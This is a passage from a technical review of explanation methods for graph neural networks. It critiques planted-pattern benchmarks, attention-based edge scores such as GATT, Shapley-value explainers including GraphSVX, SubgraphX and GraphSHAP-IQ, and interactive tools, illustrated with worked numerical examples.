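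The class still depends on more than the path. A node is "two hops away" only if none of its direct neighbours is infected, so a network has to take all of them into account. If t had another neighbour r and r became infected, the class would change to "one hop away". A method that gave some credit to the link r–t, for carrying the message that r is healthy, could be faithful and still lose points. The class for distant nodes has no path at all, and a bias term may be enough to predict it.

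An earlier infection task shows that explainers can differ even when the rule is simple. In *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), a sick node infects its neighbours over "non-virtual" links unless they are immune, and the network predicts the state of every node one step later. For a healthy node 2 that caught the disease from node 1, sensitivity analysis gave most of the relevance to node 2 itself, since being sicker at the start would make it sicker at the end. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave node 2 a negative contribution for being healthy, and gave positive contributions to node 1 and the link between them. It gave nothing to node 4, because the network's max pooling ignored that node. Only layer-wise relevance propagation produced an explanation that resembles how the infection spread, but sensitivity analysis correctly described the effect of small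 changes to the input.

The other two benchmarks test communities and negative evidence. In the published code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, the infection and community experiments use four-layer networks by default, and the negative evidence experiment uses a single layer. Negative evidence is a natural test for GNNExplainer because its mask gives a 0 both to edges that count against the class and to edges that do not matter.

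### Remedies, and what a planted-pattern score can show

Faber and colleagues keep a planted answer but change the data so that an accurate network has to use it. Himmelhuber and colleagues propose keeping the data and testing several candidate patterns around each target, such as the triangle, the square and the house. The correct explanation is the pattern for which the trained network predicts the right class with the lowest entropy. This makes the correct explanation depend on the network instead of the designers' intentions. But the test is also close to GNNExplainer's objective, which rewards low uncertainty, so a method with a different aim, such as finding necessary edges, would be at a disadvantage.

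The other remedies are easier to accept. An explainer should check that the model still predicts the original class from the final subgraph, and try the next best subgraph if it does not. Researchers should report recall and the area under the precision-recall curve, and choose the number of edges by searching on separate data instead of copying it from the planted pattern.

Other work makes the data more varied or more realistic. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* includes ShapeGGen, which generates graphs of different sizes and levels of homophily and aims to avoid the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified. In its experiments, leading explainers failed when the correct explanation was large, a weakness that six-edge houses would not expose. Tortorella (2025) derives correct explanations from real graph classification datasets. The procedure finds substructures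 that a message-passing network can detect by repeatedly recolouring each node according to its own colour and those of its neighbours. It then keeps the graphs in which one substructure separates the classes. This deals with mismatched architectures, but a network might still use another feature that distinguishes the same graphs.

*DT+GNN* (2022) avoids that uncertainty by replacing the small neural networks inside each layer with decision trees, so a person can read the learned rules and compare them with the known rules of Infection, BA-Shapes and other artificial datasets. For an ordinary network, an easier check is to delete the planted pattern and see whether the prediction changes, then keep only the pattern and see whether the prediction stays the same. If the network passes both checks, the pattern is at least a reasonable explanation for that target, and an explainer's failure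 to find any of it needs explaining.

Without such checks, a low score could mean either that the explainer is bad or that the network doesn't use the pattern. A high score is more informative if a method that doesn't use the network scores much lower on the same graphs. Chaszczewicz describes a test from image classification that would help here. Researchers applied saliency methods to networks trained on random labels, and many of the resulting maps still looked sensible. If an explainer finds the house just as well in a network trained on random labels, it would find the house whether or not the real network uses it.

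Planted-pattern scores may still be useful for ranking explainers. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared them with scores for necessity and sufficiency. The two kinds of score had a strong positive rank correlation across explainers on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules. An explainer that finds more of the pattern therefore tends to find parts that the network needs. But the correlation is between averages over many targets, so a user cannot infer from it whether the explanation of a single prediction is faithful.

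## Attention weights as edge contributions

A graph attention network (GAT) computes an attention weight for every edge, which a user can read without fitting a mask or computing a gradient. These weights alone do not show how much an edge contributed to a prediction, because a network with several layers has several weights for the same edge, and each weight multiplies a message that may support the predicted class or count against it.

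Researchers debated whether attention explains predictions in text models before the question arose for graphs. As *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) recounts, Jain and Wallace found that attention often did not correlate with gradient-based importance scores, and that different attention weights could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on how attention is tested. A researcher could check, for instance, how well the network performs with equal attention weights, or whether networks trained from different random seeds learn similar weights.

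Jain and Wallace's second finding is easy to reproduce in a graph. If neighbours a and b send the target identical messages, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give exactly the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

### What averaging over layers loses

The usual way to get one number per edge is to average its attention weights over all layers. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), which introduced PGExplainer, defines its attention baseline this way. *When Prompts Ignore Structure* (2026) still uses averaging, scoring nodes by their mean attention over heads and layers.

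Averaging an edge's attention weights ignores its position in the computation tree. Consider a two-layer network with target t on the four-paper graph with links t–a, t–b and a–c, where each link counts as two edges, one per direction. Suppose attention is uniform, so every node gives equal weight to itself and each of its neighbours. Node t divides its attention among three nodes and node c between two, so the edge from a to t averages 0.33 and the edge from a to c averages 0.50. Yet the edge from a to c cannot affect the prediction, because the information it carries would need a third layer to get back to t.

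The average also includes weights that have no effect. The edge from c to a appears in the computation tree only in the first layer, so the weight that a gives to c in the second layer cannot affect t, but it still counts for half of the average. The edge from a to t appears in both layers, but averaging does not count its second use as an additional contribution.

This casts doubt on older comparisons. The attention baseline that did worse than GNNExplainer on planted patterns used averaged weights, so the averaging may explain some of the gap.

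### GATT: weighting each occurrence

Shin and colleagues keep the attention weights but combine them differently. Their method, GATT, which they also describe in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Interpretations of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024), finds every occurrence of an edge in the computation tree. It multiplies the attention weight at each one by the weights on all later steps to the target, then adds up the products.

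Let $\alpha^{(l)}_{vu}$ be the weight that node v gives to node u in layer l. For target t, the score of the edge from u to v is

$$\phi_t(u \to v) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} C^{(l)}_{tv}\,\alpha^{(l)}_{vu},$$

where $C^{(l)}_{tv}$ is the total weight of all routes from v to t through the layers after l. If $A^{(l)}$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer l, with one row per receiving node, then

$$C^{(l)} = A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(l+1)}, \qquad C^{(L)} = I.$$

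The identity matrix I covers the last layer, where an edge counts only if it leads directly into the target. The matrix products already sum over the walks, so there is no need to list them.

In a two-layer example from Shin and colleagues, an edge leads from a neighbour into the target. The target gives this neighbour a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, where it also gives itself 0.25. The edge's second-layer occurrence contributes 0.25. Its first-layer occurrence has to pass through the target's self-loop in the second layer, so it contributes 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and the edge scores 0.25 + 0.225 = 0.475. Averaging the edge's two attention weights would give 0.575, mostly because of the 0.9, whose effect the second layer reduces to a quarter.

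For the four-paper graph with equal attention, the two methods give these scores:

| Edge | Average over layers | GATT |
|---|---|---|
| a → t | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| b → t | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| t → b | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| t → a | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| c → a | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| a → c | 0.50 | 0 |

GATT puts the edges into the target first and gives nothing to the edge from a to c.

The GATT score of an edge is the expected number of times a random walk crosses it. The walk starts at the target node and takes one step back per layer, choosing each step with the probability given by the attention weights. Because the walk has L steps in an L-layer network, the scores of all edges, including self-loops, add up to L however confident the network is in its prediction. The scores therefore divide up attention, while the contributions in a linear network or in GNN-LRP divide up the class score.

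El, Choudhury and colleagues (*Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, 2025) also multiply attention matrices across layers, after averaging the heads within each layer. They study graph transformers, some of which let every node attend to every other node. Attention in the first and second layers was only weakly correlated, which they took to suggest that averaging over layers may not be enough. Their product gives one number per pair of nodes, so it shows how much attention reaches t from c but not which edges it crossed.

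### Weakening one edge at a time

To test GATT, Shin and colleagues took 100 target nodes from each dataset and weakened the surrounding edges one at a time. They recorded how far the network's confidence in its prediction fell, then correlated the falls with the edge scores. These are the correlations for two-layer networks on Cora:

| Network | GATT | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.847 | 0.176 |
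| GATv2 | 0.104 | 0.012 |

The improvement is very large for GAT. For GATv2, GATT does better than averaging, but its scores are almost unrelated to the effect of weakening an edge. Correlations were also weak for SuperGAT, another attention network, at 0.13 to 0.17. The strong result for GAT may therefore be the exception among attention networks.

Even the 0.847 may depend little on what the network learned. In the four-paper table, GATT ranks the edges sensibly when every node spreads its attention equally, only because its formula depends on the graph's structure. Edges into the target tend to matter more than edges farther out, and edges that cannot reach it have no effect. A score based only on these facts would correlate with the effect of weakening an edge.

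This possibility is realistic on Cora. *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks* (2018) found that, on Cora and Citeseer, most nodes in a GAT weight their neighbours almost equally, especially nodes with few neighbours. Even nodes with many neighbours often gave none of them much more weight than the others. If the networks in the GATT experiments behaved similarly, the GATT scores would be close to the crossing counts of an ordinary random walk.

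A direct check would be to compute GATT's formula with equal weights in place of the learned ones, leave the trained network unchanged, and compare the correlations. If equal weights gave 0.80, the computation tree would account for nearly all of the correlation. Shin and colleagues compare GATT with simpler ways of combining the same attention weights, but they do not appear to have tried equal weights. This ablation can show that position in the tree matters, but it cannot separate learned attention from graph structure because every version uses the learned weights. The control would take little work, because *Source code for GAtt* already includes a demonstration on Cora.

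### A weakened edge still carries a message

In their test, Shin and colleagues weaken an edge by setting its attention coefficient to zero before the softmax, but the softmax turns a score of zero into a positive weight. In the earlier example, the scores of 0, 2 and 1 for t, a and b gave weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Setting the score of a to zero lowers its weight only to 0.21, so a still supplies about a fifth of the mixture. Its score would have to be minus infinity to remove its contribution entirely.

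Setting a score to zero can even strengthen an edge. If the score of a had been −1, its weight would have been 0.09, and the change would have more than doubled that weight.

A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a score of zero has no special meaning. Scores of −2, 0 and −1 give the same three weights as 0, 2 and 1. With the first set, however, the score of a is already zero, so "weakening" it changes nothing. Two networks with identical attention weights and identical predictions can therefore get different results in this test.

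Removing the neighbour altogether gives a clearer answer, although the softmax then redistributes its weight. Di Mauro and colleagues point out for GATv2 that setting only the neighbour's message to zero avoids this. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports a removal test on a different kind of model, built for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join many nodes. On the NTU2012 dataset, removing the neighbour with the largest learned weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random neighbour. For the top ten neighbours the ratio was 3.0, because ten neighbours account for most of the achievable effect. The result was weaker on a second dataset, Pokec. Learned weights can therefore identify influential neighbours, but this is little evidence about GAT, whose weights multiply messages in a different architecture.

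### The gap between GAT and GATv2

Shin and colleagues attribute the gap to GAT's static attention, which gives every node the same ranking of any neighbours they share. The two networks do differ in this way, but the difference does not explain the result by itself, because a fixed ranking could be just as unrelated to an edge's effect as a ranking that changes with the target.

The weakening operation suggests another explanation. GAT applies LeakyReLU last, so it shrinks negative scores towards zero, usually to a fifth of their size. GATv2 applies LeakyReLU before taking a weighted sum, so its final scores can be strongly negative. Suppose a target and one neighbour have scores of zero, and a second neighbour has a score of −3 before any shrinking. GAT turns the −3 into −0.6, which gives that neighbour a weight of 0.22. In GATv2, a final score of −3 gives it a weight of 0.02. Setting the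 score to zero raises the weight to 0.33 in both models. In GATv2, an edge that had almost no weight therefore becomes as strong as the others, so an edge with a very low GATT score may then have a large effect on the prediction.

If trained GATv2 networks have many strongly negative scores, the correlation would be lower even if their attention were a good guide to the effect of removing an edge. Nobody seems to have checked this, which would require counting the negative scores and rerunning the test with the edge's weight set to zero after the softmax. There also appears to be no published replication of the original test or reply to it, so the cause of the gap is still unknown. For now, the results support using GATT on GAT more than on attention networks in general.

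### Planted paths of infection

GATv2 does much better on planted patterns. In the Infection benchmark, where the correct explanation is the path from the nearest infected node, GATT scored 0.998 out of 1 for GAT and 0.863 for GATv2. Even the GATv2 score is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.104 on Cora if both tests measure the same thing.

The two evaluations measure different things, since one compares scores with an answer key and the other compares them with the network's response to a change. The two tasks also differ in how much they need attention. If a healthy node has 49 healthy neighbours and one infected neighbour, the infected one contributes only about 2% of an equal mixture. An attention network can make that signal much clearer by giving the infected neighbour a larger weight, so training strongly favours concentrating attention on the path. In Cora, a paper's neighbours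 are mostly on its own topic, so an equal mixture of their words already points to the right class.

Infection also suits static attention. An infected neighbour is more informative than a healthy one for every target node, so the same ranking works for all of them. In a graph where the same neighbour was decisive for one target and irrelevant to another, GAT's weights would be less able to adapt, and its advantage over GATv2 might disappear.

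### The messages that attention multiplies

Attention weights are never negative, so no way of combining them can produce evidence against a class. The missing information is in the value vectors, which are transformed versions of the neighbours' features. El and colleagues' equations show that an attention layer multiplies each weight by one of these vectors, but GATT and the product of attention matrices both leave them out.

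A one-layer example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the attention weights are still 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the messages from t, a and b have values of 1, −1 and 5 for the predicted class. The class score is the weighted sum, 0.65. The last column shows the result of recomputing the softmax after the deletion.

| Node | Attention | Value of message | Product | Change in score if deleted |
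|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | target stays in |
| a | 0.67 | −1 | −0.67 | +3.28 |
| b | 0.24 | 5 | 1.22 | −1.41 |

With a single layer, GATT's edge scores are the attention weights, so GATT ranks neighbour a first. But a is the main evidence against the class, and deleting it would raise the class score to 3.92. Neighbour b, which has only about a quarter of the attention, makes the class score positive.

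The fall in the score when neighbour j disappears from such a layer is

$$\alpha_j\,(s_j - m_{-j}),$$

where $s_j$ is the value of its message and $m_{-j}$ is the weighted average of the messages that remain. Attention supplies only the first factor. If all the messages have the same value, the second factor is zero for every neighbour and no deletion changes the score, however unequal the weights are. In a citation network where a paper and its neighbours share a topic, the second factor may often be small and may vary more between neighbours than attention does.

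Signed methods can distinguish supporting nodes from opposing ones, which attention weights cannot. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) colours supporting nodes red and opposing nodes blue, and notes that an important node is not necessarily supportive. In its BA-Shapes examples, the target node's own contribution is near zero, which the attention weight on its self-loop could not reveal.

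The same omission affects how we should read differences between networks. El and colleagues found that graph transformers with similar accuracy had distinct attention patterns on graphs whose linked nodes often belong to different classes. They conclude that the networks use different algorithmic strategies. This may be right, but networks can also differ in attention while passing on much the same information, as when two neighbours send identical messages. Comparing the weighted messages would help tell these cases apart.

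*Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) addresses a different weakness, the instability of attention under small changes to the graph. Its experiments add 20 nodes and 20 random edges, choose the new nodes' features to disturb the network as much as possible, and compare a node's most heavily weighted neighbours before and after. The paper proposes a variant, FGAI, that keeps the most important attention weights stable and lets the rest change. Stability makes an explanation easier to reproduce, but in the example above, a stable weight of 0.67 on node a would still point to the wrong neighbour.

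Multiplying each attention weight by the value of its message, as in the fourth column of the table, restores the sign of each contribution. For a single layer with a linear output, the products add up exactly to the class score. Deeper networks also need a rule for passing the score back through their nonlinear steps, such as the one in GNN-LRP. The products also leave out how node features affect the attention weights. In the example, the features of a help determine how much weight is left for b, but the −0.67 does not include that effect.

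## Shapley values for neighbours that act together

Removing neighbours one at a time gives redundant neighbours a contribution of zero, even when the prediction depends entirely on them. Suppose a paper is linked to two papers on genetic algorithms, a and b, and the model gives "genetic algorithms" a score of 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, so each gets a contribution of zero. Such redundancy also makes planted patterns unreliable as a ground truth for explanations. It is probably common in citation networks, because most of a paper's neighbours share its topic.

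### Single neighbours and pairs

Shapley values, which average over the orders in which neighbours could arrive, avoid this problem. Let v(S) be the score when only the neighbours in the set S are present, and let n be the number of neighbours in the full set N. The Shapley value of neighbour i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

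The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. In the example, a raises the score by 1 if it arrives first and by 0 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The same holds for b, and the two values add up to the full score of 1.

Two values of 0.5 do not show that either neighbour would be enough. If the score were 1 only when both were present, whichever arrived second would raise it by 1, and each would again average 0.5. The pairwise interaction separates these cases. For neighbours i and j, joining a set S that contains neither, it is

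$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S),$$

averaged over all such sets S, with equal total weight for each size of S. With only two neighbours, S is always empty. In the redundancy example the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

| | Either neighbour is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing a | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction of a and b | −1 | 1 |

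The interaction is −1 because each neighbour adds 1 when it is alone, so two independent neighbours would add 2, but together a and b add only 1. The pair still supports the class, despite the negative sign. If a and b were instead redundant evidence against the class, so that either or both gave a score of −1, the interaction would be −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 1. A negative interaction therefore indicates redundancy only when the neighbours support the class.

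Redundancy also makes individual scores small. If any one of ten neighbours is enough to produce the prediction, each has a Shapley value of 0.1 and each pair has an interaction of −0.11. The prediction would stay the same if any nine were removed, but these small values make the evidence for it look weak.

### Sampling coalitions: GraphSVX and SubgraphX

To explain a prediction for a target node, we can treat the other nodes in its receptive field as players in a game. For each set of players, called a coalition, we run the trained network with the real features of its members and replace the other players' features with a baseline, such as zeros or the average over the graph. All edges stay in place. The coalition's value is the target's resulting score for its predicted class. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the real score and the score with every neighbour at the baseline.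 Computing them is difficult because 20 neighbours already form more than a million coalitions.

*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. The players are the nodes around the target and the target's own features. GraphSVX gives an absent feature its average value, but cuts an absent node's links without changing its features. If a coalition contains a distant node but not the nodes that connect it to the target, GraphSVX restores one shortest path and gives the nodes along it average features.

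It then fits a linear model to the sampled scores, with one coefficient per player:

$$g(S)=\phi_0+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i .$$

Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight because they are the most informative about single players. With four players, a coalition of one or three has a weight of 0.25 and a coalition of two has a weight of 0.125. The fit must also match the scores of the empty and the full coalition. In the redundancy example, the two coefficients must therefore add up to 1, although the coalitions {a} and {b} would each be fitted best by a coefficient of 1. The best overall fit is 0.5 for each, which is the Shapley value.

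GraphSVX saves more time by varying the neighbours only while all of the target's features are present, and varying the features only while the target has no neighbours. For ten features and ten neighbours, this reduces about a million combinations to 2,048. Duval and Malliaros report that the explanations stayed the same. In principle, though, if a feature matters only in combination with a certain neighbour, GraphSVX would give the feature a contribution of zero and attribute their whole joint effect to the neighbour.

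GraphSVX beat GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and one other method on five of six tasks with planted patterns. Four of the six tasks were node classification. Duval and Malliaros also added random nodes to Cora and PubMed, retrained a GAT and counted how many of them appeared in the explanations. GraphSVX included almost none, and GNNExplainer did nearly as well. The test is valid only if the network ignores the added nodes. As evidence that it does, Duval and Malliaros report that these nodes had an average attention weight of 0.11, against 0.15 for ordinary nodes. That is about three quarters of the ordinary weight, so a faithful explanation might have to include some of the added nodes.

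*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which looks for a connected group of nodes instead of scoring each node. The search starts from the target's receptive field and removes one node at a time until the group is small enough. It repeats this 20 times, favouring removals that have led to high scores or that it has rarely tried. To score a group, SubgraphX treats it as a single player and estimates its Shapley value from 100 random coalitions of the group and nearby nodes. Absent nodes get zero features, while the target always keeps its own.

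In the redundancy example, the pair {a, b} scores 1 as a single player and a alone scores 0.5, so the search would prefer the pair. A group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores. If three neighbours were interchangeable, two of them would score 0.5 as a group, but their separate scores would add up to 0.67.

Yuan and colleagues tested SubgraphX on only one node classification dataset, BA-Shapes. SubgraphX marked complete houses in the examples they show, but its deletion fidelity was slightly lower than PGExplainer's. It had the highest fidelity in their other five experiments, all on whole graphs. On BA-Shapes, the search could remove only the nodes with the most links. House nodes have fewer links than nodes in the base graph, so this restriction steers the search towards the house whether or not the network uses it.

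### GraphSHAP-IQ: exact values from small receptive fields

Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, avoid sampling error by finding out which groups of nodes cannot interact. Their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, explains predictions about whole graphs. It is based on the Möbius interaction, which is the part of the score that appears only when every member of a group S is present:

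$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

In the redundancy example, the Möbius interaction m is 1 for a, 1 for b and −1 for the pair. Splitting each interaction equally among its members gives the Shapley values, so a gets 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A similar formula gives pairwise interactions. If most Möbius interactions are known to be zero, only the rest need computing.

Any interaction that includes a node outside the receptive field of node i is zero. If node d is outside the field, changing the features of d cannot change the embedding of i, whichever other nodes are present. The interaction of d with a node a inside the field is v({a, d}) − v({a}) − v({d}) + v(∅). Adding d changes nothing, so v({a, d}) equals v({a}), v({d}) equals v(∅), and the four terms cancel. The terms for larger groups that include d cancel in pairs in the same way.

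To predict a property of a whole graph, a network pools the embeddings of all nodes and passes the result to an output layer. GraphSHAP-IQ requires both steps to be linear, for example a sum followed by a single linear layer. The interactions in the graph's score are then weighted sums of those in the node embeddings, so a group of nodes can interact only if it fits inside some node's receptive field. In a chain of 30 nodes with a one-layer network, each receptive field contains at most three consecutive nodes, so only 116 of the 2³⁰ (about a billion) coalitions fit inside one. GraphSHAP-IQ runs the network once for each of these 116 coalitions, computes their Möbius interactions and converts these interactions into Shapley values.

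The linearity assumption applies only to what follows the message-passing layers, which can be nonlinear and use attention. The explained score must be a logit because softmax is nonlinear. With a ReLU after pooling, atoms at opposite ends of a molecule could interact, since their combined total would determine whether the ReLU is on. Muschalik and colleagues trained a network with a nonlinear output on molecules and found interactions beyond the receptive fields. Its accuracy was similar to the linear version's, and so were its explanations in terms of single atoms and pairs.

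They report how much GraphSHAP-IQ reduces the number of network runs on eight chemical datasets, including these four:

| Dataset | Average nodes | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 20.6 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10² |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | 10⁵ | 10⁴ | 10² |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 10⁵ | 10³ | 10² |
| COX2 | 41.2 | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |

PROTEINS and COX2 have graphs of similar size, but the PROTEINS graphs are four times as dense, so their receptive fields are larger and the savings are much smaller. For graphs with very large receptive fields, Muschalik and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the number of runs instead of performing them.

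GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs of the network for one molecule of 30 atoms. The network had correctly predicted that the molecule causes mutations, and the largest contributions came from interactions within its NO₂ groups, not from the nitrogen atoms alone. In a network that detects benzene rings, the largest positive interaction in a molecule of 21 atoms involved all six carbon atoms of the ring. Shapley values would split that interaction equally among the six atoms, so they would not show that it depends on the complete ring.

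### One target node and the cost of a hub

The receptive-field argument also holds for node classification, where it doesn't need the linearity assumption. The target's score depends only on its own embedding, so nodes outside its receptive field have Shapley values and interactions of zero, even if the explained score is a probability. GraphSVX already used this to discard distant nodes. But a receptive field with k other nodes still has 2ᵏ coalitions. The large savings in the table come from covering a graph with many small receptive fields, and a single target has only one.

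The pooling argument can still reduce the computation somewhat in a standard two-layer GCN, because there is no ReLU after the last layer. The target's logit is therefore a weighted sum of the first-layer vectors of the target and its neighbours, and each of these vectors depends only on a node and its direct neighbours. Suppose the target has five neighbours and each of those has ten more of its own. The receptive field then has 56 nodes, which form 2⁵⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, coalitions. Nodes that reach the target through different neighbours cannot interact, so at most 2⁶ + 5 × 2¹² = 20,544 coalitions need to be evaluated. This follows from the proof by Muschalik and colleagues, although their experiments cover only predictions for whole graphs. The argument fails for a GAT, where the softmax in the last layer makes each neighbour's weight depend on all the others.

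It does not help with a hub either, because the hub's own first-layer vector depends on all its neighbours together. With 200 neighbours there are 2²⁰⁰ coalitions, or about 10⁶⁰. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, measured how quickly the cost of GraphSHAP-IQ rises on molecules:

| Nodes in largest receptive field | Network runs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,607 | 1.7 |
| 13 | 17,037 | 12.7 |
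| 16 | 86,319 | 171 |
| 17 | 286,782 | 928 |

At the speed in the last row, a target with 30 neighbours would take about 40 days.

GraphSHAP-IQ can also stop at groups of a chosen size and assign the unexplained remainder to the whole receptive field. Muschalik and colleagues found that this works well when most interactions involve few nodes, but redundant neighbours create interactions among large groups. For example, if any one of ten neighbours is enough for a score of 1 and an eleventh is irrelevant, the single-node interactions add up to 10 and the pairs to −45. Stopping at pairs therefore leaves a remainder of 36 to share equally among all eleven. The irrelevant neighbour would get 3.27 instead of 0, and each useful one would get −0.23 instead of 0.1.

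Heidari and Rabusseau instead train a small model to imitate the network's scores across coalitions, then compute Shapley values from that model. On small molecules, these values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones, where 1 means identical proportions. The small model stores a table of numbers for each node, and every link multiplies the table's size by at least two in practice. This is manageable for atoms with a few bonds, but a hub with 200 links would again need about 10⁶⁰ entries. For large graphs, Heidari and Rabusseau therefore merge the nodes into 12 to 18 groups, which loses some detail. Fitting a linear model to sampled coalitions, as GraphSVX does, remains practical for hubs. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025) describes the same approach for cases with too many players to enumerate.

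### The choice of baseline

Even exact Shapley values depend on how the method treats absent neighbours. Suppose a one-layer network scores a target by averaging the feature scores of the target and its neighbours, a and b. The feature scores are 0 for the target, 6 for a and 3 for b, so the network gives the target a score of 3. The method could give absent neighbours zero features, give them the average features of the three papers, or remove them from the graph.

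| Absent neighbours | Score without a and b | Value of a | Value of b | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| get zero features | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| get average features | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| leave the graph | 0 | 2.25 | 0.75 | −1.5 |

Each row gives the exact Shapley values for its own game. With zero features, the values equal the exact contributions in a linear network. With average features, b gets a value of zero because its own features are average. When neighbours leave the graph, the network averages over fewer papers, so a alone gives a score of 3 and b alone gives 1.5. The interaction of −1.5 comes only from this change in weights, although it looks like redundancy between the papers' contents. The weights also change when single edges are deleted, which complicates that method too.

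The right game depends on which contribution is being measured. Masking a neighbour's features measures what its words add to the prediction while its link remains, and removing the node measures what the neighbour adds as a whole. Muschalik and colleagues mask with average features because networks trained on complete molecules perform poorly on isolated fragments. SubgraphX masks with zeros and GraphSVX cuts links, so their values for the same target are not directly comparable.

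A poor choice of replacement features can make the explanation uninformative. In BA-Shapes, every node has the same features, so replacing them with the average changes nothing. Every Shapley value would then be zero, even for a network that classifies the nodes perfectly.

Heidari and Rabusseau call single-node Shapley values robust to the choice of baseline, but their experiment does not test this. For each baseline, they compared the values from their small model with the exact values for that same baseline. The similarity was at least 0.976 every time, which shows that the model approximates the exact values well for each baseline but does not show that those values are similar across baselines. Their comparison of masking with node removal has the same limitation. They had exact values for both methods on the same 15 molecules, so they could have compared the two sets directly without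 running the network again.

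## Embedding maps and representative nodes

A contribution score describes one prediction, so a user who wants to know why a network keeps making a certain mistake needs more context. Interactive tools add context by showing explanations beside the graph and a map of the embeddings, where nodes with similar embeddings should be close together. Other methods use the embeddings to select a few representative nodes that describe how the network treats a whole class. These displays are a good source of hypotheses, which still need to be tested on the network.

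### Node 1536

*InteractiveGNNExplainer* (Singh and Mukherjea, 2025) links several views of a two-layer GCN or GAT. When the user selects a node, the tool highlights it in the graph and on the embedding map, and lists its neighbours with their true and predicted classes. It can also run GNNExplainer, which fits a mask over the edges, and it plots the attention weights if the network is a GAT. The user can add or remove nodes and edges, and the tool reruns the network on the edited graph.

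The main example is node 1536 in Cora, a "Theory" paper that the GCN classified as "Neural Networks". All four of its neighbours are also Theory papers, but the GCN misclassified three of them as Neural Networks. On the map, node 1536 was near the Neural Networks cluster. GNNExplainer gave three of the node's edges a score of 0.74 and the fourth 0.73. Singh and Mukherjea suspected that the misclassified neighbours had caused the error, so they removed the edge to one of them, node 2580. The prediction for node 1536 then changed to Theory.

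Singh and Mukherjea take this as confirmation of GNNExplainer's findings, but the scores did not single out the edge to node 2580, since the correctly classified neighbour scored almost the same as the other three. The evidence came from removing that edge, which changed the GCN's prediction to Theory. Singh and Mukherjea do not report removing each of the other edges in turn, which would show whether only the edge to node 2580 has this effect or whether the prediction was so close to the boundary that losing any neighbour would have changed it.

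GNNExplainer's small optimisation steps may explain why the scores are so similar. Common settings are 100 steps of about 0.01 each, so a mask parameter that starts near zero and rises at every step ends near 1. The sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, so every edge that consistently favours the predicted class would get a score of about 0.73, whether its effect is large or small. Singh and Mukherjea do not give their settings, but if they were similar, the four scores may show only the direction of each edge's effect.

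They also interpret the result as evidence of "error propagation" from the neighbours. But a GCN does not pass predicted classes along edges. In the second layer, node 1536 receives node 2580's first-layer vector, while node 2580's predicted class comes from its own second layer. The two errors more likely have a common cause, such as words or linked papers that affect both predictions. Some of those papers may be two hops from node 1536. The neighbour panel lists only direct neighbours, so it omits part of what a two-layer network uses.

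A second case study compares a GCN and a GAT on CiteSeer and concludes that the GAT's explanations are more focused. It gives no measurements and describes the GCN's explanation only as what GNNExplainer "might" highlight. Singh and Mukherjea acknowledge the lack of a user study as a limitation. The best evidence for the tool therefore comes from a single edit to one node's neighbourhood.

### Neighbours by hop and patterns of error

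An earlier tool, CorGIE, shows the hops that the neighbour panel omits. *Visualizing Graph Neural Networks with CorGIE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a layout with the selected nodes in a box on the left, their direct neighbours in the next box, and nodes two and three hops away in further boxes to the right. Each node appears only once, in the box for its shortest distance from the selected nodes, so the layout shows the receptive field but not the repeated occurrences of nodes in the computation tree. The embedding map is in a separate view.

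CorGIE also plots pairs of nodes by their distance in the embedding space and their distance in the graph. To define the graph distance, let $N_k(u)$ be the set of nodes within k hops of u. The distance between u and v is then

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{|N_k(u)\cap N_k(v)|}{|N_k(u)\cup N_k(v)|}.$$

On Cora, Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of papers that were close in graph distance but far apart in a GAT's embeddings. One such pair had a graph distance of only 0.23. The two papers shared a single direct neighbour, but that neighbour had many links, so they shared many two-hop neighbours.

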